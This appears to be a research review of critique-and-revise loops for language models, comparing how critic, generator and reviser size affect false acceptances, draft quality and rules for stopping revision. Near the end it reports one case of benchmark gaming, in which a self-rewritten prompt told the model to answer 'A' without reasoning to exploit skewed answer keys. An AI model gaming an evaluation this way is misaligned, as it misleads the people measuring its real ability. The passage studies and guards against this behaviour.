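The model that wrote the drafts had a large effect on how often the critic accepted wrong answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. If its verdicts were independent and the drafts stayed wrong, it would take an average of 3.1 critiques to give its first approval to a Llama draft and 1.2 for a Qwen3 draft.

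Weak generators contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving an answer more often than strong ones. When strong generators are wrong, their answers tend to be internally consistent. For instance, a strong generator might miss a case near the start and then reason correctly from there to a wrong result.

Harder questions cause false rejections because critics often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A critic whose own solution is wrong may reject a correct draft. In the hard group of problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake.

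Zhou and colleagues found that solving ability predicted judging ability most strongly on problems of medium difficulty. On one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and the older Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but their verdicts were almost equally accurate, at roughly 70% (the average of a critic's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones). On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their verdicts differed in accuracy by about ten percentage points. Parameter count is an even less direct guide to judging ability than solving ability is, since the 72B model solved fewer of the hard problems than the 32B one.

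Reasoning training also affects how models of the same size judge answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Qwen models with reasoning training accepted more of their own wrong answers than the versions without it, and rejected fewer of their right ones. But they were better at judging other model families' answers, so the training did not weaken their judgment in general.

This is probably because the training also changed the drafts. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A model that checks its work as it writes has already removed many of the errors it can catch, so the remaining errors are the ones it is most likely to miss again as a critic.

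Letting the critic reason for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. Both caught more errors on easier questions but still had more trouble detecting wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones.

### Weak critics that reject too much

A critic can reject a faulty draft without finding the real fault. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined how models had reached their verdicts. For the weaker pair of Qwen models, they called 30% to 75% of the correct rejections "lucky" because the model had not done the work to justify them. In a critique loop, a rejection like this prevents early approval but gives the reviser little help in fixing the draft.

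False acceptances still outnumbered false rejections for every pair of models. The reviewers found that models usually accepted wrong answers because they had done too little checking. Models that rejected right answers had often checked at length but made a mistake, such as deriving a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle. Extra effort could therefore reduce early approval without reducing false rejections.

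A larger critic may still judge a draft correctly without giving useful comments. Saunders and colleagues' models, including the larger ones, seemed able to detect some flaws that they could not describe in a critique.

The most direct evidence that weak critics can be too strict comes from *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models could judge the previous step of a task that used external software tools. Some steps were correct, and others contained errors such as choosing an unsuitable tool or giving it the wrong input. Models that performed poorly tended to mark correct steps as errors, which would cause needless rounds in a critique loop.

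Poor performance had little to do with size. The table gives the scores, out of 100, for detecting whether a step contained an error.

| Family | 7B or 8B model | 70B or 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 56.4 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 83.8 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Making a model roughly nine or ten times as large changed its score by at most 4.3 points, and in two of the three families the smaller model did better. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised the score by 27 points at 8B and 23 points at 70B. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4o, which scored 78.7. Size also had no consistent effect on how well models named the type of error. On that measure, the larger model scored about nine points higher than the smaller one in Qwen2.5 and about eight points lower in Llama 3.1.

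Weak critics in this test could also be too lenient. When a model had chosen the wrong tool but given it valid inputs, the tool returned no error message, and many models failed to react to the mistake. The same critic could therefore reject a sound step and accept a faulty one. Huang and colleagues' detection score doesn't separate these two errors, so it can't show whether larger critics made either one more often.

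### Whether larger critics say more, and whether it matters

Some evidence supports the claim that larger critics give more feedback. Yang and colleagues report that their 32B critic detected more errors than their 0.6B critic, whose comments were mostly sound but less complete. At least some of the larger critic's extra comments were therefore about real faults.

More capable critics can also be harsher about the same work. In *RAudit* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 1,000 cases of causal reasoning, including whether revision after criticism had improved the answers. For three of the five models that wrote the answers, revision helped on balance according to GPT-4o's verdicts but did harm according to GPT-5.2's. The two judges differ in training as well as ability, and OpenAI has not published their sizes.

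Small models can also write long critiques. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B's aesthetic critiques averaged 281 words without guidance, compared with 54 for people. Its average ranged from 75 to 339 words depending on the prompt. A word limit could easily hide any effect of model size, and McAleese and colleagues changed the number of comments CriticGPT made without changing the model.

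Length is also a poor measure of how useful a critique is. Many researchers use another language model to rate critiques, and the one in *MM-CRITIC* (2025) tended to score longer critiques higher. A critic could raise its score by adding needless comments. In the same paper, the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the 72B version.

In another experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with suggestions from the strongest model. With the suggestions, they found about 50% more faults. The largest increase was in minor faults, but they also found more major and critical ones.

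Some of the summaries contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. People working alone found it 27% of the time, and people with the model's suggestions found it 45% of the time. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so the extra criticisms were mostly valid, though often minor. But people had chosen which of the model's suggestions to use, and a reviser that followed every suggestion might have done worse. The experiment also used only one model, so we can't tell from it whether larger models make more needless comments.

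### An experiment that would test the claim

No published experiment appears to have changed only the critic's size and measured when the loop stopped, how long the comments were or how many were off-target. RefineBench recorded when models stopped, but the models it compared differed in training as well as size, and each wrote its own drafts.

A suitable experiment would use critics from one model family, such as Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and give them all the same drafts. The researchers would need to know the quality of each draft in advance. For the scheduling task, they could write plans that miss no one, one person or two people, and check the number missed with a short program. The drafts should come from a different model family, so that no critic judges its own work or that of a closely related model.

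Every critic would receive the same prompt, word for word, because Jin and Chen found that asking for an explanation and a fix can make a critic stricter. The prompt would include the task's criteria and allow the critic to say that nothing needs to change. It should not set a tight length limit, which would suppress the extra comments that the experiment is meant to count.

Reviewers who don't know which critic wrote a comment could mark it as necessary, correct but unnecessary, or off-target. The researchers would report false acceptances and false rejections separately, and count replies with no usable verdict as a third outcome. Running each critic with and without extended reasoning would show how much of any difference between critics came from the reasoning rather than from size.

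Measuring the stopping round takes more care. In an ordinary loop, a larger critic may give better comments, which improve the next draft, so it might stop sooner even if it were stricter. To avoid this, the researchers could save six successive drafts from one loop, show them to every critic in the same order, and record the first draft each one accepts.

The experiment would also need about 350 wrong drafts for each critic in a simple comparison of two critics. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false acceptance rate from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer may be enough if both critics judge the same drafts.

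If the common claim is right, the smallest critics will accept faulty drafts early in the series, while the largest will keep rejecting good ones with comments that reviewers mark as unnecessary. If larger critics are simply better judges, they will also reject more of the faulty drafts but accept the good ones at least as readily as the small critics do.

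## How much does critic size change the final draft?

After one round of revision, the size of the critic seems to affect the final draft much less than the size of the generator or the reviser. The main evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who changed the size of one model at a time. An earlier and much smaller experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests a larger effect, because small critics often made programs worse and large ones usually improved them.

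### One role at a time

Yang and colleagues varied the size of the generator, the critic and the reviser. Starting with a 32B Qwen3 model in all three roles, they replaced the generator, then the critic and then the reviser with each of five smaller models. They did the same with Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B.

The models scheduled meetings, summarised news articles, solved logic puzzles, made programs faster and supplied a missing sentence in a story. Each task had 500 examples, except the puzzles, which had 320. A schedule passed only if it met every constraint, and a program passed only if it was faster and still correct. GPT-4 rated how well the supplied sentences fitted their stories.

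The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the size of one model changed. Each cell lists the Qwen3 figure first and the Gemma 3 figure second.

| Task | Generator size | Critic size | Reviser size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
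| Faster programs | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

Critic size had the smallest effect in all ten comparisons. Reviser size had the largest effect on every task with Qwen3, but generator size mattered more on three of the five tasks with Gemma 3. The evidence that critic size matters least is therefore stronger than the evidence that reviser size matters most.

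A gap of nine points in meeting planning is still large enough to matter in practice. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. If six equally good critics each had their own set of 500 tasks and about half of the final drafts were correct, the best and worst scores would differ by almost six points on average. Giving every critic the same tasks reduces this variation, but even so, a gap of four points is weak evidence that critic size had any effect on the programs.

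Yang and colleagues also had the reviser rewrite each draft without a critic's comments. Adding the 0.6B critic raised scores above this baseline by about 10 points in meeting planning, 9 to 11 for programs, 8 for puzzles, 5 for summaries and 4 for story sentences. These are averages over different sizes of generator or reviser, so they are only roughly comparable with the gaps in the table. Having a critic seems to have mattered more than its size for programs, puzzles and story sentences, but size may have mattered more for summaries.

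Revising changes a draft even when nobody comments on it, so a comparison with uncriticised revision is important. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, had GPT-4o revise research proposals twice. When GPT-4o was told only to write an improved version, the proposals moved over two thirds as far from their source papers as they did when another copy of GPT-4o supplied comments. This measures change, not quality, but without such a comparison, researchers could easily attribute the reviser's own changes to the critic.

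Some of the evidence that small critics can help larger models does not separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second pass. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a 3.8B critic with a 14B model that wrote and revised the answers. The success rate on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. They tested bad critiques but not revision without a critique. For each task, they looked for a critique that had led the model to spoil a correct answer, and reused it for all 16 of the model's attempts. The model still succeeded at least once on 88.0% of tasks, compared with 77.8% without revision and 90.8% with the ordinary critiques. Most of the gain on IFEval may therefore come from the second pass.

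The comments mattered more on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With 16 attempts, the ordinary critiques raised the success rate from 83.8% to 90.4%, while the rate was 83.3% with the bad ones.

### Why a fuller critique may add little

A larger critic could fail to improve the final draft because its comments are hardly better than a smaller critic's, or because the reviser does not use the better comments. Yang and colleagues rated samples of critiques by hand and found some evidence for both explanations. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the 0.6B critic's comments and 70% of the 32B critic's were not misleading. The sample appears to have been 50 critiques from each, so the difference would be three critiques. A critique that is not misleading could also be of little use. It may be more surprising that 30% of the largest critic's comments were misleading, even though the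 puzzles had at most ten cells to fill in.

The larger critic's more complete comments could identify errors that the smaller critic's comments missed. In one schedule, Ronald needed a 75-minute meeting but got only 60 minutes, and Nancy's meeting began at 10:50, although she wasn't available until 11:15. The 0.6B critic's comments covered only the error in Ronald's meeting, while the 32B critic's covered both.

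The critic's omission of the second fault could easily matter, because a plan that breaks any constraint scores zero. Extending Ronald's meeting by 15 minutes would delay Nancy's only until 11:05, which is still too early. But the reviser also has the list of constraints, so it can correct this fault itself if it checks Nancy's hours as it rebuilds the schedule.

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) replaced smaller critics with larger ones on a set of writing tasks, keeping the draft and reviser the same. A 120B model that did not see the revisions consistently rated the larger critics' comments as better. On average, though, the reviser followed these comments about as closely as the smaller critics', and the final drafts improved little more. In some comparisons, the reviser followed the larger critic's comments less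 closely.

Kim and colleagues then kept the draft and the critique the same and used larger revisers, which followed the comments more closely and improved the drafts more. For writing, then, the reviser often did not turn the better comments available into a better draft. Kim and colleagues suggest that a comment can identify a real weakness and still be too abstract or too difficult for a particular reviser to act on. Language models gave all of these scores, so the larger critics' comments may have scored higher partly because they sounded better than they were. An 8B critic trained to help a particular reviser did better than a 120B critic without that training, so a critic's size matters less than whether its comments suit the reviser.

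### The size of the reviser

A reviser that is too small can make a draft worse even when the critic is right. Yang and colleagues used 32B models as generator and critic and tested 30 combinations of task and reviser size. In 12 of them, the revised drafts scored below the first drafts. The 0.6B reviser lowered the score on all five tasks, while the 14B and 32B revisers lowered it on none. With Gemma 3, the score fell in 8 of 20 combinations.

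The researchers then examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply it. In the other nine, it followed misleading advice that the 32B reviser had ignored. Because they had chosen cases in which the small reviser did worse than the large one, the sample shows how a small reviser fails but not how often a large one ignores bad advice.

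In self-critique, a small model is both critic and reviser, so when its drafts get worse, poor revision can be mistaken for poor criticism. *CriticGen* (2026) gives a less extreme comparison within one model family, in which models revised answers using a scoring rubric. Qwen2.5-7B made 10.8% of the answers worse, and Qwen2.5-32B made 4.3% worse.

Another way to isolate the reviser is to give it feedback that is always correct and complete. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set writing tasks with rules that a program could check. One type of task required an exact number of words, and after each draft the program reported the current count and how many words to add or remove. The other types required particular words in particular places, or limited the number and content of the sentences. Each model wrote a draft and could revise it up to eight times. The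 table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.1% | 29.8% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
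| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better on average. But Llama 3.1 8B beat a Qwen3 model four times its size and did slightly better than Llama 3.1 70B. Better first drafts do not explain its lead. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B to an exact length, Llama succeeded on 84.6% and Qwen3 on 15.8%. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to revising ability across families, as it is to judging ability.

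These results also show that a loop can run too long even when none of the feedback is excessive. On the exact-length tasks, Qwen3 32B failed 70% of the time after eight revisions. Its critic would have appeared to keep finding things to change, but every comment was true, necessary and specific. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word.

Much more capable revisers can get stuck too. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered an off-topic question that it should have declined. Its revisions changed parts of the response that the feedback had not covered, so all five attempts failed the same criterion. Other revisions in the study addressed all the feedback but broke a requirement the previous draft had met.

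### The programming experiment

Xie and colleagues tested every combination of 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5-Coder models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The generator revised its own programs, and the critic saw the results of running them. The table shows the percentage change in the number of problems solved, relative to the first drafts.

| Generator and reviser | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic | Average |
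|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33.3% | +22.2% | −11.1% | −7.4% |
| 14B | −9.1% | −9.1% | +9.1% | −3.0% |
| 32B | 0.0% | +30.0% | +50.0% | +26.7% |
| Average | −14.1% | +14.4% | +16.0% | |

Xie and colleagues conclude that small critics often do harm, and that a critic less capable than the generator typically makes the generator's programs worse. The table gives some support to the first conclusion but little to the second. In the three combinations with a critic smaller than the generator, the number of solved problems fell in one, stayed the same in another and rose by 30% in the third. The largest critic also made the smallest generator's programs worse.

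These percentages are probably based on very few problems. The figures in the three rows are multiples of one ninth, one eleventh and one tenth, so the generators probably solved 9, 11 and 10 problems at first. If so, the 7B generator lost three problems with the 7B critic, and the biggest gain in the table was five. If the 7B and 32B critics led to different results on exactly five problems, all in favour of the larger critic, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, just short of significance at the usual threshold.

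The 50% gain is better supported than the other figures. In a separate test of the same 32B pair, averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 11.8%, a relative gain of 49% but an absolute gain of 3.9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues report their gaps in percentage points, so the largest effect in the programming experiment is about the same size as their four-point gap for making programs faster. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of unit. The relative figure is still informative, since solving about 50% more problems is a real improvement on a benchmark this hard.

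### What could explain the difference

The two experiments also differed in several other ways, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Difference | Yang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Five tasks, two limited to easier problems | Hard programming problems | The effect of critic size varied by task |
| What the critic saw | The task and the draft | Also the results of running the program | Made a large difference for a 32B critic |
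| Who revised | A separate model of fixed size | The generator | Reviser size matters, but the programming experiment cannot isolate it |
| Size relative to the other models | Critics of six sizes, with 32B, 14B or 8B models in the other roles | Three sizes in every combination | Critic size mattered least whichever size filled the other roles |

The most promising explanation for why critic size matters more here is that the critic sees the results of running the program. When Xie and colleagues gave the 32B critic these results, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 11.8%. Without them, it rose only to 8.4%. Sending the raw results straight to the reviser gave 9.0%, so the critic helped mainly by interpreting them, for instance by tracing a failed test to the line that caused it. A small critic may be much worse at this than at commenting on a draft it has only read, but that is a guess, because the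 comparison covers only the 32B model.

The choice of reviser probably explains part of the result in the first row, because a 7B model revised those programs and small revisers often damage correct work even when given good advice. The reviser cannot explain the result in the last row, where the same 32B model revised every program and larger critics still gave better results.

Relative size seems less likely to explain the conflict, because Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their experiment with 14B and then 8B models in the two fixed roles.

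Difficulty could also matter, because a reviser can often solve an easy problem without much help from the critic. Yang and colleagues left out schedules with more than five people and puzzles with more than ten cells because even their largest model struggled with them. On harder problems, the content of the comments can make a large difference. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem and compared a bare statement that the answer was wrong with detailed comments from GPT-4.1 mini. With the detailed comments, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, 26.7 percentage points more than with the bare statement. The difference on GPQA was 10.6 points.

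However, GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answers, and full solutions for the contest problems, so its comments were probably better than a critic of any size could write in an ordinary loop. Even so, every reviser stopped improving before it reached the accuracy that fully using the feedback would have given, mainly because the revisers did not act on clear and accurate comments.

### Results over several rounds

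The experiment by Yang and colleagues had only one round and no verdict, so it cannot show when a critic would stop. The prompts asked for faults or improvements and did not give the critic the option of saying that the draft was good enough. The experiment also limited every reply to 700 tokens, or roughly 500 words, which would have cut off long feedback and hidden any tendency of large critics to write far too much.

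A second round could make critic size matter more or less. After the reviser extends Ronald's meeting, the 0.6B critic might flag that Nancy's is too early. The small critic's loop would then produce the same final plan as the large critic's, but in two rounds instead of one, contrary to the common claim that small critics stop sooner. Or the small critic might approve the plan after the first repair, and Nancy's meeting would stay wrong.

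In the most relevant multi-round experiment, *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of critic mattered much less than the choice of generator. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each wrote and revised solutions to 367 competitive programming problems, with Codestral, Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-R1 as the critic. An online judge tested each program, and the loop ended when a program passed or after three revisions.

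GPT-5 solved 39 problems at first and 85 to 90 after revision, depending on the critic. GPT-4 solved 15 at first and 31 to 38 after revision. The choice of critic therefore changed the result by at most seven problems, compared with about 50 for the choice of generator. DeepSeek-R1 was the most effective critic, but it differs from the other two in reasoning training as well as size. The judge decided when to stop, so the experiment didn't test the critics' verdicts.

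In the same study, letting the models see their earlier attempts may have mattered more than the choice of critic. It raised the final success rate by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points on a sample of 47 problems. That is only four or five problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues did let the critic's verdict end the revision loop. They compared two critics, the 32B Qwen2.5-Coder model and GPT-4o, which is probably larger. The same Qwen model wrote and revised the programs with both critics. Its first drafts were correct 7.9% of the time on CodeContests, the harder benchmark, and 77.8% of the time on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks.

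| Critic | CodeContests, one round | CodeContests, up to five | MBPP+, one round | MBPP+, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8.4% | 9.2% | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 12.5% | 77.5% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o was a better critic than Qwen on the hard problems but a worse one on the easy ones. On MBPP+, five rounds of GPT-4o's criticism led the reviser to fix programs for 4.3% of the tasks and break them for 7.6%. With Qwen as the critic, the figures were 3.8% and 5.6%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o sent more programs back, which would help when nearly all of them were wrong and do harm when most were right. The final scores are not enough to confirm this, because worse advice on the rejected programs could cause the same damage.

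Models of the same size can respond differently to repeated criticism. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that criticised and corrected answers to mathematics and science questions over several rounds. Each model was both critic and reviser, and had to make a fresh analysis every round instead of deciding whether to stop. Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-72B benefited less and less from later rounds, while the general version of Qwen2.5-72B held steady. The two Qwen models have the same number of parameters, so the difference between them must come from something else, most likely their training.

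After one round of self-critique, average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points for every model except OpenAI's o1-mini. The Qwen math model's average fell the most, but nearly all of that drop came from one set of multiple-choice science questions, where its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 50.7%.

The accuracy of o1-mini rose by 3.3 points, and it kept its advantage in later rounds. Tang and colleagues attribute this to better critique ability, which could well have come from its training for reasoning. But some of its first answers were unusually poor. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it started at 68.1%, while every other model started above 86%. Self-critique raised it to 87.5%, roughly where the weakest of the others had started.

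## Ways to make a critic stop at the right time

A developer can change the rule that ends the loop or train the critic to give better verdicts. Most fixes reduce one kind of error but risk increasing another, so the choice depends on whether the critic more often accepts bad drafts or sends back good ones.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance phrase | Needless rounds | Early approval |
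| Threshold on stated confidence | Needless rounds | Early approval, often severely |
| Stopping when the text settles | Needless rounds | Faults left in a stable draft |
| Several approvals before stopping | False acceptance | False rejection and cost |
| Evidence accumulated over rounds | Approval of answers to tasks the system cannot solve | Delay, and tasks with no answer |
| Training the critic | Either error, depending on the reward | The error that the reward neglects |
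| External check | Both errors | Faults that the check doesn't cover |

### Acceptance phrases and stated confidence

Yu and colleagues combine an acceptance phrase with an optional confidence threshold and a limit on model calls. One language model fills every role:

1. The model writes an answer and, if there is a threshold, states its confidence in it.
2. If the stated confidence reaches the threshold, the loop returns the answer.
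3. Otherwise, the model critiques the answer. If it replies CONFIRMED, the loop returns the answer.
4. If it proposes a change instead, it revises the answer, and the loop goes back to step 2 unless it has reached the limit.

The table gives accuracy on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, with a limit of three calls and no confidence threshold.

| Method | Multi-step reasoning | GSM8K | MATH |
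|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 73.8% | 93.6% | 26.2% |
| Most common of three separate answers | 74.5% | 96.8% | 35.6% |
| Revision that ignores the phrase | 71.2% | 97.0% | 36.8% |
| Revision that stops at the phrase | 74.0% | 97.8% | 40.4% |

Stopping at the phrase did better than ignoring it on all three benchmarks, perhaps because the extra rounds made some correct answers wrong. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. Stopping also saved money, because it used an average of 2.1 to 2.4 calls per question instead of three.

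The large gain on MATH, a set of competition problems, starts from a suspiciously low score. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B got only 31.6% of first answers right, whereas Xi and colleagues report 45.7% for a fine-tuned 7B model from the same series. If the scoring software missed some correct first answers because of their formatting, part of the gain may come from second replies in a format it could read.

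Taken at face value, the MATH result also includes at least 208 false acceptances. The phrase ended the loop on 410 of the 500 problems (82%), but only 202 of the 500 final answers were correct.

The confidence threshold did not help. Yu and colleagues tried values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 100 reasoning questions, and at each value the loop stopped at the first draft for every question. With the threshold at 0.9, the model reported at least 90% confidence in all 100 answers, but only 77 were right. The rule avoided false rejections only because it accepted every answer, including the 23 wrong ones.

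### Stopping when the text settles

A loop that ends when the drafts stop changing doesn't depend on the critic's verdict. To compare such a rule with others, Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 questions, then worked out where each rule would have stopped on those same drafts. The table compares the results with those from always writing six drafts.

| Rule | Average stopping point | Tokens used | Quality score |
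|---|---|---|---|
| Always one draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Always three drafts | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Also stop when the quality score doesn't rise | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring draft | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The rule based on meaning saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed limit of three drafts saved more tokens and matched it on quality, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more sophisticated rule. Adding a quality score made the loop stop earlier but more than doubled its cost, because a language model had to score every draft.

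The last row is weaker evidence than it appears for choosing the best draft instead of the best moment to stop, because the same noisy scores both selected the draft and measured its quality. If all six drafts were equally good and their scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest-scoring one would produce about the same gain.

The rule is most useful with a critic that never approves, as in Shrivastava's experiment. It does not help with one that approves too soon, and a draft that has stopped changing can still be wrong.

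### Asking the critic more than once

To guard against early approval, a developer can require a critic to approve the same draft several times. Suppose the critic accepts a wrong draft 30% of the time and a correct one 80% of the time. If three approvals are required and the verdicts are independent, a wrong draft passes with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. A correct draft passes with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%, so the loop sends back almost half of the correct drafts.

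Requiring two approvals out of three is less strict than requiring all three. A wrong draft then passes 21.6% of the time and a correct one 89.6%, so both errors fall, but false acceptance falls much less than it does when all three must approve.

These figures depend heavily on independence. To see how much, suppose that with probability $\rho$ all three verdicts are copies of one another, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two verdicts is then $\rho$, and a draft that passes one check with probability $p$ passes all three with probability

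$$\rho p + (1-\rho)p^3$$

The middle rows of the table use the lowest and highest correlations that Zhang and Martinez found on their evenly balanced items.

| Correlation | Wrong drafts that pass all three | Correct drafts that pass all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 51.2% |
| 0.50 | 16.4% | 65.6% |
| 0.93 | 28.1% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.93, three checks are roughly as useful as one. The difference between independent and correlated checks grows in a long loop. If the reviser produces five wrong drafts in a row, a single check per draft approves at least one of them 83% of the time. Three independent checks per draft reduce this to 13%, but three checks with a correlation of 0.50 reduce it only to 59%, even if verdicts on different drafts are independent.

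Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how much repeating an evaluation improves accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts at the same command-line task, one successful and one failed. It scored the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs after one evaluation and 77.5% after averaging 16. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 such judgments would be right 98% of the time. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to biases that repeated evaluations share on harder examples, which averaging cannot remove.

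Asking different questions may work better than repeating one. Kwok and colleagues scored three criteria separately: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the right format, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%, a small improvement.

They also found that a coarse score loses information. In one case, two attempts to speed up a database query differed in whether the agent had properly checked its result. On a scale of 1 to 5, Gemini gave them the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations. Kwok and colleagues then used a 20-point scale and averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability Gemini assigned to each, instead of taking only the most likely score. The better attempt then scored higher in 77 evaluations and lower in 23. This could help a program choose among drafts, but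 the highest-scoring draft may still not be good enough to accept.

Requiring two approvals raised accuracy by almost five points in the Blocksworld experiment by Bohnet and colleagues. Repeated approval probably works best when the critic's errors are oversights and the reviser can avoid damaging the good drafts that the stricter rule sends back.

### Evidence accumulated over rounds

The risk of a false approval builds up over a long loop, as with GPT-4's Blocksworld plans. To limit this risk, Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, compare each draft's score with those of wrong drafts. The developer collects wrong drafts that scored well. For each new draft, the software calculates $p$, roughly the share of this collection that scored at least as high. It converts $p$ into a number that is large when $p$ is small, multiplies these numbers across rounds, and accepts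 the current draft once the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk.

One standard conversion is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. If only 4% of the wrong drafts scored as high as the new one, $e$ is 2.5. At 25%, $e$ is 1, which leaves the product unchanged, and at 100% it is 0.5, which halves the product. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the product must reach 20, which takes four rounds at 4% ($2.5^4 = 39$), since three give only $2.5^3 = 15.6$. Moderate evidence can add up this way even if no single score is convincing. The constant 90% confidence in Yu and colleagues' experiment would never lead to approval, because wrong answers received it too.

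On MBPP+, this rule released fewer wrong programs prematurely than rules based on confidence or stable scores, and it still released answers on many of the tasks that the system eventually solved. However, it delays answers and leaves some tasks without an approved one.

The mathematical guarantee covers only tasks that the system cannot reliably solve. On those, the chance of ever approving an answer is at most $\alpha$. On a solvable task, the rule can still accept a wrong early draft.

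The guarantee also requires that, given everything that happened in earlier rounds, scores on unsolvable tasks don't tend to be higher than those in the collection. This is a demanding condition, and repeated mistakes could break it. A critic that misreads Emily's hours may give every version of the faulty schedule a high score, and the software would treat each score as new evidence. Cho and Sun fill the collection with high-scoring failures to make the test stricter, but this helps only if those failures are at least as deceptive as the new ones.

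A different statistical test can detect when revision has stopped paying. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, study systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt or a set of instructions and test each version on tasks with known answers. For each task, let $X$ be 1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they do equally well. The software keeps a running total, called wealth, and multiplies it for each task by

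$$1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth having and $\lambda$ is the size of a bet that improvement has ended. Tasks that get worse raise the wealth, and tasks that improve lower it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the largest bet allowed, 0.5, a round in which none of 200 tasks changes multiplies the wealth by 2.7. Three such rounds bring it almost to 20, the level at which Yin and colleagues stop.

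The software starts a new total in each round, so early gains cannot hide a later stall. When any total reaches 20, the loop ends and returns the version from just before that total began. On a question-answering benchmark, the test stopped a 40-round run at round 4 and returned the version from round 1. Stopping early saved 91.6% of the tokens, and the returned version scored 82.4% on new questions, compared with 82.0% for the full run. On a mathematics benchmark, a late version contained an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which exploited an uneven spread of correct answers. The test had stopped the loop eight rounds before that version appeared.

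This test can end revision before a late improvement. If worthwhile gains continue, it guarantees only an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, so one could easily occur in a 40-round run. It also needs a set of tasks with known answers, so it suits improving a reusable prompt but not deciding when to stop revising one essay.

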